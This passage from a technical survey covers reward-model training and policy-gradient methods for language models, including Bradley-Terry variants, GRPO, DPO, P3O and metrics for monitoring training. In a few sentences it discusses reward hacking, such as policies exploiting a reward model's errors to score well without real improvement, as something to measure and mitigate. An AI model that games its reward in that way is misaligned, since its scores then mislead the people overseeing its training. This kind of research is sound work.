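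To compare these remedies, Hong and colleagues treated a strong reward model's preferences as the ground truth. They trained on 51,200 pairs and tested on new prompts, on responses from models absent from the training data, and on both together. Reward models trained with BSR matched the strong model's preferences more closely than those trained with the ordinary, hinge or normalised losses. In a larger experiment, a policy trained against an 8-billion-parameter BSR reward model wrote responses 40% shorter than one trained against an ordinary reward model, with a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0.

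Xie and colleagues found no such benefit on RewardBench, where adding BSR to Gemma left the average at 72.2 and lowered the Reasoning score from 75.4 to 74.4. The two results are compatible, because limiting extreme rewards may help most when training pushes a policy toward responses that the reward model overrates. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) addresses the same overconfidence by building the reward from a few non-negative factors and modelling the uncertainty about them. On hard comparisons in the RM-Bench reward-model benchmark, the method cut the correlation between reward and response length from 0.49 to 0.12.

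### Learning only the order

The Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model to match preference probabilities, which is harder than ranking responses. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only *order consistency*, meaning that it ranks any two responses as the true reward would. This is enough for picking the best of several samples, but not for the KL-penalised objective, which weighs reward against divergence and therefore depends on the size of the reward differences.

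Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with noisy labels will also tend to agree with the true order, but the guarantee is weak. For example, if the model matches 99.75% of labels and judges are right at least 97.3% of the time on every pair, the theorem guarantees the correct order for only 75% of pairs. Human preference labels are rarely that accurate, so the evidence for their method comes mainly from experiments.

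The method ignores the pairing and labels every chosen response 1 and every rejected response 0. It then trains an ordinary classifier on individual responses and uses the classifier's log-odds as the reward. The classifier estimates how often a response would be chosen over a random alternative.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in over 12,000 runs, varying the language model, the dataset, the number of labels and the share of wrong labels. They measured how much the reward model improved the choice among 500 sampled responses. Classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose, but Bradley-Terry models did better when that share was below 10%.

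These were small neural networks and decision trees trained on fixed representations, and other reward models simulated the judges. The representations could not grow as they did in Hong and colleagues' experiments, so the ranking may differ when training updates the whole language model.

In the same experiments, comparing responses to *different* prompts had an advantage, especially when responses to the same prompt were of similar quality. Cross-prompt pairs tend to have larger reward gaps, which makes wrong labels less likely. Simulated judges can easily compare answers to unrelated questions, but people may find it harder. DPO cannot use these pairs directly, because β log Z(x) would not cancel.

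### Ratings against comparisons

A reward model can also learn to predict ratings by regression, which minimises the squared error. This is hard to compare with the pairwise loss because the two usually need different data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of data for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response for helpfulness and also marked the preferred one as slightly better, better or much better, which gives a preference strength m of 1, 2 or 3.

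The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference overall. They trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on the remaining 6,766 pairs, in some runs after training it to predict the helpfulness ratings. The table gives average RewardBench scores.

| Training loss | Starting from Llama | Starting from the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
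| Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry, m subtracted from the gap | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by m | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the best pairwise loss did about equally well, and combining them did slightly better. Extrapolating the change in parameters between the ratings model and the model that scored 93.7 raised the score to 94.1, the highest on the leaderboard in October 2024. Wang and colleagues conclude that the choice of method matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the annotations, including the strength of each preference.

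However, that strength has to be reliable. Multiplying the loss by m gained 1.2 points here, but only 0.1 to 0.3 in Xie and colleagues' experiments, which took m from the ratings in a large mixture of datasets. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 97.9 on Reasoning with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so the weakness that NormBT corrects in models of 2 to 3 billion parameters may be much smaller in larger ones, although the training data differed too.

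The pairwise loss leaves the level of the rewards arbitrary, which can matter when the rewards are later used to train a policy. The regression model's scores mostly stayed within the ratings' range of 0 to 4, while the 94.1 model's ranged from −33.5 to 2.7.

### Reducing variance when the preference model is wrong

The Bradley-Terry model can be wrong because people's preferences are circular, or because the reward model is too simple to represent the true reward. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, keep the simple reward model but first train a more flexible auxiliary model to predict preferences. They then minimise the average of

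The reward model's training loss is the loss on the judge's label for a pair, minus the expected loss on the same pair, plus the expected loss on new pairs from the reference policy. Both expected losses use the auxiliary model's probabilities.

If the labelled responses also came from the reference policy, the two added terms cancel on average, so they introduce no bias even when the auxiliary model is poor. When the auxiliary model is accurate, they reduce the variance, because the new pairs need no human labels and one can generate as many as compute allows. Ye and colleagues call the method variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), the same name as the unrelated method for diffusion models.

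The earlier breakdown of gradient variance into label, pair and prompt terms shows when this can help. An accurate auxiliary model removes the pair term, which is the variance of (p − q)g. Here p is the true win rate, q is the reward model's prediction and g is now the gradient of the reward difference. If the reward model can match every win rate, p − q is zero at the end of training, so there is no pair term left to remove. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' theory, in which the variance of the final parameters falls only if the reward or preference model is wrong.

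Even then the reduction may be modest. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for two equally common pairs whose true win rates are 0.9 and 0.5, and g is the same unit vector for both. The label term is 0.17 and the pair term is 0.04, so a perfect auxiliary model would cut the variance by about a fifth.

On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, judges preferred the method's responses to those of nine other methods 53–98% of the time. The lower end is close to chance. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related method for training the policy. With enough data, it reaches the correct answer if either the preference model or the reference policy is right.

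### Reward models that reason before judging

Some reward models write out their reasoning before they judge a response. Wang and colleagues trained one to imitate people's written justifications, and it scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for a version that only named the better response. Later projects have used reinforcement learning instead, often giving a reward of 1 when the model's verdict matches the human choice and 0 otherwise. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) found that this approach was often unstable and frequently worse than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

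Their model writes some reasoning, o, about a single response y. Its score is then the probability that it would answer "Yes" when asked whether the response is good. The preference data contain no reasoning, so the probability used for training has to average over everything the model might have written:

p(y) = average over o of π(Yes | y, o).

The chosen response wins with probability p_w / (p_w + p_l), which is the Bradley-Terry model with log p(y) as the reward. The gradient of the loss therefore has the familiar form,

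−[p_l / (p_w + p_l)] · (∇ log p_w − ∇ log p_l).

This is difficult because log p is the logarithm of an average over possible pieces of reasoning. If two equally likely pieces of reasoning give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the log of their average is −0.69, but the average of their logs is −1.20. In many models with unobserved variables, one can maximise the average of the logs because it is a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Here the log-likelihood is log p_w − log(p_w + p_l), and the minus sign turns the lower bound on the second logarithm into an upper bound. The estimator must also account for how changing the parameters changes the reasoning the model writes.

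Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization (BTPO) samples n pieces of reasoning for each response and estimates

∇ log p ≈ Σ ω_i [∇ log π(Yes | y, o_i) + ∇ log π(o_i | y)],

where ω_i is the "Yes" probability after reasoning o_i, divided by the sum of all n such probabilities. In the example, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. For a chosen response, training mostly reinforces the reasoning that led to a favourable verdict. For a rejected response, it discourages that reasoning. The factor p_l / (p_w + p_l), estimated from the same samples, gives more weight to pairs the model gets wrong, which a simple reward of 1 or 0 does not.

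The estimate becomes exact as n grows, but is biased for small n because it divides one noisy average by another. As with diffusion models, a larger batch of pairs does not remove this bias. With one sample per response, ω is always 1, whether or not the reasoning was useful. Feng and colleagues update the reasoning with GRPO, using the weights as rewards, so their training follows the formula only approximately.

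They tested BTPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following and mathematics, with 14,000 to 20,000 training pairs for each. They report stable training and consistently better results than earlier methods for training reasoning reward models. The test sets contain 784 to 1,000 pairs, so an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, and small differences between methods could be due to chance. Reasoning also increases the compute needed for each score. Wang and colleagues estimate that an ordinary reward model uses about as much compute per score as generating one token, while a model that explains its judgement can need hundreds of tokens.

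## Updating the policy with rewards learned from comparisons

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change the model's loss, so the level of the scores is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. A policy gradient uses the rewards themselves, not just the gaps between them, so these constants can make policy training very noisy.

### What an arbitrary constant does to the gradient

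Suppose one parameter (a logit) controls the choice between two responses, A and B, which are currently equally likely. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Two reward models each score A 0.4 higher than B, so they both predict that judges prefer A 60% of the time and have the same loss.

| Rewards of A and B | Gradient if the policy draws A | Gradient if it draws B | Mean | Standard deviation |
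|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.2 and 9.8 | +5.1 | −4.9 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.2 and −0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the first reward model, each draw makes the sampled response more likely, whether or not it is the better one. Half the steps move the policy in the wrong direction, and it takes 2,500 draws to reduce the standard deviation of the average gradient estimate to the size of its mean. With the second reward model, one draw gives the exact gradient.

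The mean is the same in both rows because adding a constant c to every reward changes it by c times the average of ∇ log π(y|x). That average is zero, since the probabilities always sum to 1 and their gradients therefore cancel. Christiano and colleagues shifted all rewards to an overall mean of zero, which removes only the constant that all prompts share. If one prompt's rewards centre on 10 and another's on −10, the overall mean is already zero, but both prompts still give noisy gradients.

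### Baselines that remove the constant

Subtracting a baseline solves the problem if the baseline includes the same constant. The result is the advantage. In the example, a baseline of 10 turns the first row into the second. A baseline of 9 leaves advantages of 1.2 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the noise here is half the baseline's error.

PPO takes its baseline from a value network, a second model that learns to predict the reward from the prompt and the text so far. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that two reward models that differ only by a constant for each prompt can give different PPO updates on the same batch, even if the value network starts from the same parameters. The value network has to learn each prompt's constant from noisy rewards, so these constants should add the most noise to the updates early in training and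 on unfamiliar prompts.

One can avoid the value network by sampling several responses to each prompt and using the average reward of the others as each one's baseline. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, write this leave-one-out advantage, for response i among K, as

A_i = r_i − (average of the other K − 1 rewards) = (1/(K − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} (r_i − r_j).

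Only differences between rewards for the same prompt remain, so the constant cancels. The baseline doesn't depend on response i, so it introduces no bias. With K = 2 in the example, the gradient estimate is 0 when the policy draws the same response twice and 0.2 when it draws each response once. The estimate's standard deviation is 0.1, compared with 3.5 for two draws without a baseline. Xu and colleagues also use the formula to replace the reward model with one that predicts reward differences directly. They send pairs with uncertain predictions to a stronger AI judge.

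The average reward is often not the best baseline. In the earlier example of a good response worth 1 with probability 0.9, subtracting the average of 0.9 increased the variance, whereas subtracting 0.1 would have removed it completely. The best choice also changes when the responses came from a different version of the policy, because the update then multiplies each term by w, the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability under that version. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive the baseline

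average of R·w² / average of w²,

ignoring differences in gradient length. If good responses worth 1 have w = 1.1, and equally common bad responses worth 0 have w = 0.9, this baseline is 0.60 instead of 0.50. They report that an approximation to it cut gradient variance by 25–35% in mathematics training.

### The pairwise policy gradient

Wu and colleagues' own method, P3O, includes the comparison in the gradient. For two responses to the same prompt, s_1 and s_2 denote their log-probability gradients, and r_1 and r_2 denote their rewards.

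1. Start from the policy gradient, which is the sum over all responses of π(y_1) r_1 s_1.

2. Subtract the policy's average reward, the sum of π(y_2) r_2, as a baseline. Because the probabilities of y_2 add up to 1, the result is a sum over pairs of π(y_1) π(y_2) (r_1 − r_2) s_1.

3. Swap the labels 1 and 2, which leaves the total unchanged, and average the two versions. The gradient is then the average, over pairs drawn independently from the policy, of

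 ½ (r_1 − r_2)(s_1 − s_2).

For a single pair, P3O's update is the same as the leave-one-out update with K = 2. It also has the same direction as DPO's gradient, s_w − s_l, when the reward model agrees with the judge. P3O weights this direction by the reward gap, while DPO weights it by βσ(−βm), which depends on how well the policy already separates the pair. Because the direction is the same, a step on one P3O pair can lower the probability of both responses through gradient entanglement, as with DPO. But P3O's average over pairs sampled from the policy is the exact gradient of the expected reward, unlike DPO's average over a fixed dataset.

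When the samples come from a slightly older policy, P3O multiplies each term by both responses' probability ratios. Like PPO, it also limits the size of updates by clipping, either for each response separately or for the log-ratio of the two probabilities.

Wu and colleagues compared P3O with PPO and with an online version of DPO, which uses a reward model to label newly sampled pairs. They trained models of 1 and 6 billion parameters, small by current standards, on TL;DR summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. On summaries, P3O with joint clipping reached almost the same top reward with less KL divergence from the starting model, and DPO's divergence was 25% higher than P3O's at equal reward. On the helpfulness and harmlessness data, P3O gained 0.1 to 0.3 more reward than the other methods.

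GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's 57.0% of the time. DPO won 49.5% of its comparisons with P3O according to the reward model but only 45.4% according to GPT-4, so some of DPO's reward probably came from exploiting the reward model's errors. These results favour P3O, but they don't show how much the arbitrary constants hurt PPO, because P3O also has no value network and updates whole responses instead of individual tokens, as PPO does. The experiments also measured reward, divergence and win rates, not gradient noise.

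### Good responses against bad ones

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which developers often use to train reasoning models, also samples a group of responses to each prompt. Its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Including response i in its own baseline only multiplies the leave-one-out advantage by (K − 1)/K. Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect, which is easiest to see with a reward of 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one.

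Let p be the share of good responses in the group. The advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for each good response and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each bad one. Both Li and colleagues and Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, show that GRPO then contrasts good responses with bad ones. Before clipping, the group's average update is

√(p(1 − p)) · (average s of the good responses − average s of the bad ones).

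The difference in brackets is the average of s_good − s_bad over every good–bad pair in the group. With two good responses out of eight, there are 12 such pairs. The leave-one-out update has the same bracket, but its weight is p(1 − p)·K/(K − 1). For groups of eight, the weights are:

| Good responses | Leave-one-out weight | GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.125 | 0.331 |
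| 2 or 6 | 0.214 | 0.433 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.268 | 0.484 |
| 4 | 0.286 | 0.500 |

GRPO gives relatively more weight to prompts that the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The original version also divides each response's contribution by its length, which replaces s with its average per token.

In a group of two with one good response, the advantages are +1 and −1, so the update simply contrasts the two responses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this to explain a finding that groups of two can match groups of 16. It recommends larger groups when fewer than 10% of responses succeed, because most pairs would then contain two failures. At a 10% success rate, only 18% of pairs contain both a success and a failure, compared with 81% of groups of 16. But 16 responses could instead form eight pairs, each on a different prompt, and at least one pair would be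 mixed 80% of the time, so for the same number of responses, small groups lose less than the first two percentages suggest.

### Why GRPO is not equivalent to DPO

Truong and colleagues' conclusion that DPO keeps GRPO's optimisation direction holds for a single pair but not for a sum over pairs. They reason that the two methods differ only in the positive weights they put on each pair, but these weights can change the direction of the sum. If s_good − s_bad is (1, 0) for one pair and (−1, 0.2) for another, weights of 3 and 1 give a total of (2, 0.2), while weights of 1 and 3 give (−2, 0.6), which points almost the opposite way. The methods' results also differed when Truong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use tools. DPO on whole attempts scored 61.6% on Bamboogle, a test of questions that require several searches, and a version of GRPO scored 69.6%.

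*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) gives a counterexample with four responses, a to d, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. In a group containing only a and b, the mean reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, a difference of 2. In a group of all four, the difference between the advantages of a and b falls to about 0.9, although their rewards are unchanged. DPO's margin between a and b depends only on those two responses, so no rescaling of DPO can reproduce this change.

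Gaikwad also classifies leave-one-out as group-dependent, but the dependence is much weaker. The difference between two leave-one-out advantages is (r_a − r_b)·K/(K − 1), so it depends on the group size K but not on the other responses' rewards.

### When the rewards vary too little

Even without noise, learning can be slow because the gradient is small. Each pair contributes ½(r_1 − r_2)(s_1 − s_2), so the update is small if the policy's typical responses all get nearly the same reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with the reward variance, the variance of the rewards among the policy's responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the rewards of two responses. In the opening example, both reward models have a reward variance of 0.04, while their gradient variances are 25 and 0.

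Razin and colleagues' main theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the average reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the initial reward variance (averaged over prompts) to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. The limit applies to any reward, including the true reward that the reward model approximates. The proof shows that when the reward variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small as well as the gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly and the objective is flat over a wide region. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so a larger batch cannot remove this delay. The theorem gives only a lower bound on training time, so high reward variance does not guarantee fast learning.

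A reward model's accuracy, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, does not depend on the size of the gaps between rewards. A model that correctly ranks three responses but scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 is perfectly accurate but gives a very weak gradient. For a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward. A model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be much faster if it gives one truly good response a high enough reward. Which of two reward models works better can also depend on the policy, because large gaps between responses that the policy almost never writes add almost nothing to its reward variance.

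To test this, they treated a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They used its labels to train five reward models, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself. They made another model by keeping ArmoRM's exact ranking but shrinking the gaps between its rewards, and they put all the models' rewards on a common scale. The table shows three of the five trained models and the two perfectly accurate ones, ArmoRM and the version with smaller gaps.

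| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's ranking, smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained Pythia-2.8B with leave-one-out against each reward model, three times each. The model with smaller gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even beat training on ArmoRM directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The negative correlation might not hold for other reward models, because these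 figures come from only a handful, including one that the researchers deliberately made both accurate and slow. The average of reward variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Accuracy mattered more as training went on. With imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall, while policies trained with accurate ones usually reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. In another experiment, the public reward model RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy tested. Policies trained on it gained the most reward by its own scores, but their true reward did not rise as much because the model was too inaccurate.

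### Dividing by the standard deviation

Doubling every reward quadruples the reward variance. A larger step size can compensate for a smaller reward scale, so Razin and colleagues compared reward models on a common scale. GRPO rescales each prompt's rewards separately. Rewards of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 give advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22, just as rewards of 1, 0 and −1 would, so small gaps alone no longer slow policy learning.

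GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation magnifies the reward model's errors as much as the real differences. Suppose two responses truly differ by 0.02 and each reward has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The reward model then ranks them wrongly 44% of the time, and in a group of two GRPO always assigns advantages of +1 and −1, however small the measured gap. Leave-one-out makes a small update on such a pair, so a wrong ranking changes the policy less.

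Division can't help when every reward in a group is equal, and it helps only partly when nearly all are. With one success in 100 binary rewards, GRPO's weight is 0.1, ten times leave-one-out's but only a fifth of the maximum. Li and colleagues don't divide when they use their corrected baseline, because the combination restrained the updates too much. The experiment with ArmoRM's smaller gaps used leave-one-out, so it doesn't show how much of the slowdown would remain under GRPO.

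### One reward for a whole response

Leave-one-out and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage. If one bad sentence spoils a long answer, the update makes the good sentences less likely too, and only averaging over many responses can separate their effects. A response's log-probability gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients, so at a given advantage the variance grows roughly in proportion to length. If a response has 400 tokens with gradients of similar size and only 10 of them affect the reward, the other 390 contribute about 97.5% of the update's variance but nothing to its expected value.

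In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that giving each response a single reward makes training unstable, but that dividing the reward among individual tokens can amplify the reward model's errors. Their method therefore divides the reward among sentences first, then among the tokens in each sentence.

1. For each sentence, make up to three variants by deleting one word, and measure how much the reward changes.
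2. Use these changes to give the sentences weights that are never negative and add up to 1. The formula comes from bargaining theory and aims to keep any one sentence from taking most of the credit.
3. Split each sentence's weight among its tokens with a small network that trains alongside the policy.
4. Multiply the response's advantage by each token's weight relative to the average weight. Limit how large this factor can get, and mix the result with the original advantage.

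The last step limits what the method can fix because no factor is negative, so each token's own update keeps the sign of the whole response's advantage. A good sentence in a bad answer may be penalized less, but its tokens' own updates never reinforce it. Because the factors depend on the sampled response, the average update is also no longer the exact gradient of the expected reward.

Chen and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, using three seeds. To measure stability, they recorded how much the PPO objective changed from one logged step to the next.

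| How training assigns credit | Change in objective, steps 0–1,000 | Change in objective, steps 5,000–6,000 | KL divergence, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.0113 ± 0.0337 | 0.0111 ± 0.0256 | 0.0052 ± 0.0014 |
| Sentences only | 0.0013 ± 0.0220 | 0.0087 ± 0.0213 | 0.0062 ± 0.0019 |
| Tokens only | 0.0062 ± 0.0234 | 0.0095 ± 0.0170 | 0.0090 ± 0.0026 |
| Sentences, then tokens | 0.0010 ± 0.0130 | 0.0072 ± 0.0136 | 0.0084 ± 0.0029 |

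The full method has the smallest average changes, but the spreads are larger than any of the differences between methods, so this is weak evidence of greater stability. By the later steps, the policy had also moved further from the reference policy than with whole-response credit, and the reward model's scores varied almost twice as much (0.45 against 0.24). However, GPT-4o-mini preferred the full method's responses in 53.0% of comparisons and those from whole-response training in 36.5%.

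Some evidence supports the warning about token-level credit. With higher learning rates, assigning credit only to tokens made the policy drift fastest from the reference policy. In one run at the highest rate, policies trained with two earlier token-level methods kept drifting while their training reward fell below zero. This didn't happen with the sentence-based method.

The extra reward-model calls lengthened each training step from 11.7 to 21.2 seconds, but Chen and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of steps, not equal time. If the time for an ordinary step grows in proportion to its batch size, the same training time would allow about 80% more responses per step. This would cut the sampling variance by about 45% without adding bias, so the method should be expected to outperform ordinary training with a larger batch.

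Sentences are also a poor unit for proofs or code, where Chen and colleagues suggest giving feedback on each step instead. Truong and colleagues' tool-use experiments support a similar approach. They paired similar steps from successful and failed attempts and applied a DPO loss to each pair. Adding this loss to DPO on whole attempts raised the score on Bamboogle from 61.6% to 76.0%, and on GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants, from 21.3% to 36.2%.

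## What the loss, the margin and the rewards do and do not reveal

Whichever method updates the policy, people usually monitor training by the loss, the margin, the pairwise accuracy and, if a reward model scores new responses, the mean reward. All of these can improve while the model's answers get worse, because each measures something narrower than answer quality.

### Loss and margin

A falling loss on held-out pairs shows that the model is getting better at predicting which response a judge will choose. The lowest possible loss depends on how often judges agree. If 60% of them prefer the same response in every pair, a perfect model still has a loss of 0.67, barely below the 0.69 it would get by always predicting 50%. With 90% agreement, the minimum is 0.33. A held-out loss of 0.6 may therefore be poor on one dataset and unattainable on another.

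The loss depends only on the margin, so a lower loss doesn't show that chosen responses have become likelier. The loss is also an average over pairs, so it can fall without any progress on the hardest ones. Suppose the implicit reward margins of two pairs are 1 and −1, and training raises the first to 3 but leaves the second unchanged. The average loss falls from 0.81 to 0.68 and the average margin rises from 0 to 1, but the model still gets the second pair wrong. A histogram of the margins would show this.

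The size of a margin also depends on β. An implicit reward margin of 1 corresponds to a change of 10 in the log-probability difference when β = 0.1, but only 2 when β = 0.5. Dividing each margin by its β puts runs with different values of β on the same scale.

### Two kinds of accuracy

The accuracy in a DPO log is usually the *reward accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. The implicit reward measures how much the policy has changed a response's probability relative to the reference policy. The *ranking accuracy* is instead the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response the higher probability.

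Reward accuracy can disagree with how the policy ranks the two responses. Suppose the reference policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training changes these to −58 and −53. The chosen response has gained 2 and the rejected one has lost 3, so the pair counts as correct for reward accuracy. But the policy is still about 150 times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one.

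*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) derives how far the loss must fall to reverse such a ranking. Let c be the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one, which is 10 in the example. The policy ranks the pair correctly only once its log-probability margin relative to the reference reaches c, so the loss on the pair must be at most −log σ(βc). With β = 0.1, this threshold is 0.60 for c = 2, 0.31 for c = 10 and 0.007 for c = 50. Large values of c are most likely for long responses, because their log-probabilities are sums over many tokens.

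When Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the loss fell steadily, but by the point of lowest validation loss the model had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. On another dataset, AlpacaFarm, four public models trained with DPO or RLHF ranked only 40–42% of pairs correctly. Length probably explains part of this low accuracy, because chosen responses tend to be longer and longer texts have lower probabilities. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens raised the accuracy to 53–54%.

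The KL penalty keeps the policy near the reference, so a policy can rank responses wrongly even when training has worked. If a share α of judges prefers the chosen response, the best policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of writing it over the rejected one by (α/(1 − α))^(1/β). With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, that factor is 58, which is too small to reverse the ranking in the example, where the reference favours the rejected response by a factor of about 22,000. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) similarly proves that neighbouring responses in a ranked list end up in the right order if the implicit reward gap divided by β is at least as large as the reference policy's bias against the better one.

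Chen and colleagues calculated that perfect training would give the four models median ranking accuracies of 93–99%, so the penalty explains little of the shortfall. Those figures may be too high, because the calculation treated a preference as almost certain whenever all the raters of a pair agreed, and a larger group might have been divided.

Neither accuracy measures what the policy writes. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) require that an evaluation based on preference data score a single response to a prompt higher when judges are more likely to prefer it to its opponent, and that it weight prompts, responses and opponents by how often they occur. They prove that only win rates, or averages of an increasing function of the preference probability, meet both requirements. Accuracy on stored pairs fails the second because the policy may almost never write those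 responses.

In the experiments with Pythia-2.8B, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising and the test loss kept falling, but the win rate declined. Zhang and Ranganath therefore recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate, although the win rate still depends on the judge and the opposing model.

### Mean reward and comparisons across prompts

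A rise in mean reward on a fixed set of prompts means that the reward model scores the policy's responses higher on average, but most of them may not have improved. Suppose the reward rises by 10 on one prompt in ten and falls by 1 on the other nine. The mean rises by 0.1, but under the Bradley-Terry model the new policy would win only 34% of comparisons with the old one.

Comparing rewards across prompts is riskier, because the pairwise loss stays the same if a different constant is added to the rewards for each prompt. A poem with a reward of 3 may be worse than a program with a reward of −1. If the mix of prompts changes between two checkpoints, the mean reward can change even though the policy has not.

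Rewards are more comparable across prompts in practice than the loss guarantees. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) pooled responses to 378 prompts and kept the 30% that each of six reward models scored highest. People had rated the responses' helpfulness from 0 to 4. The selected sets had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the human ratings. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, preserved every ranking within a prompt but lowered the selected sets' average ratings by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The models' scores therefore contained useful information about differences between prompts, even though three of the six models had learned from pairwise preferences.

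Pairwise accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model can filter a dataset with a single threshold. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small models to match the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt, with or without an extra term for the prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the extra term lowered accuracy within prompts from 76.1% to 75.3% but raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points. Anyone filtering this way should therefore check the selected responses against ratings.

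### Strength of preference and agreement

Even for a single prompt, a larger reward gap doesn't necessarily mean a larger difference in quality. Sun and colleagues give one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry model: each response has one true reward, each annotator adds a personal bias, and the difference between an annotator's biases toward the two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, annotators share a common standard and disagree only because of random biases.

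If people want different things, the reward gap between two responses mainly measures how many of them agree on which is better. Correcting a typo might win 99% of comparisons, which gives a gap of 4.6. A response that is much better for 60% of people and much worse for the rest gets a gap of 0.41, the same as one that everybody finds very slightly better and chooses 60% of the time.

Real disagreements between annotators often reflect taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets with several annotators per pair and found substantial disagreement in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Differences over matters such as length, complexity or the meaning of an unclear prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements.

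They then tested whether small reward gaps identify these divisive pairs, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 to 0.49, even when trained on every annotator's label and not just the majority's. A reward model that predicted a mean and a variance for each response scored 0.62 on one dataset and 0.58 on the other, and it predicted preferences about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. It was trained on labels that distinguished ties, slight preferences and strong preferences. The improvement is modest, so a low predicted variance is weak evidence that people agree.

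### Two groups and one reward

Suppose half the annotators want a technical explanation and the other half want a plain one. They compare four responses in pairs, and each annotator always chooses the one they value more. The last column shows the rewards that minimise the Bradley-Terry loss when all pairs are equally common.

| Response | Value to group 1 | Value to group 2 | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
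|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Plain | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Vague | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Vague and clumsy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.53 |

The vague response gets the highest reward, although neither group likes it much. If all four responses are equally likely under the reference policy and β = 0.1, the optimal policy produces the vague response 99% of the time. The vague response has the highest reward only because it beats the clumsy version in every comparison. Without the clumsy version, the other three responses would have equal rewards.

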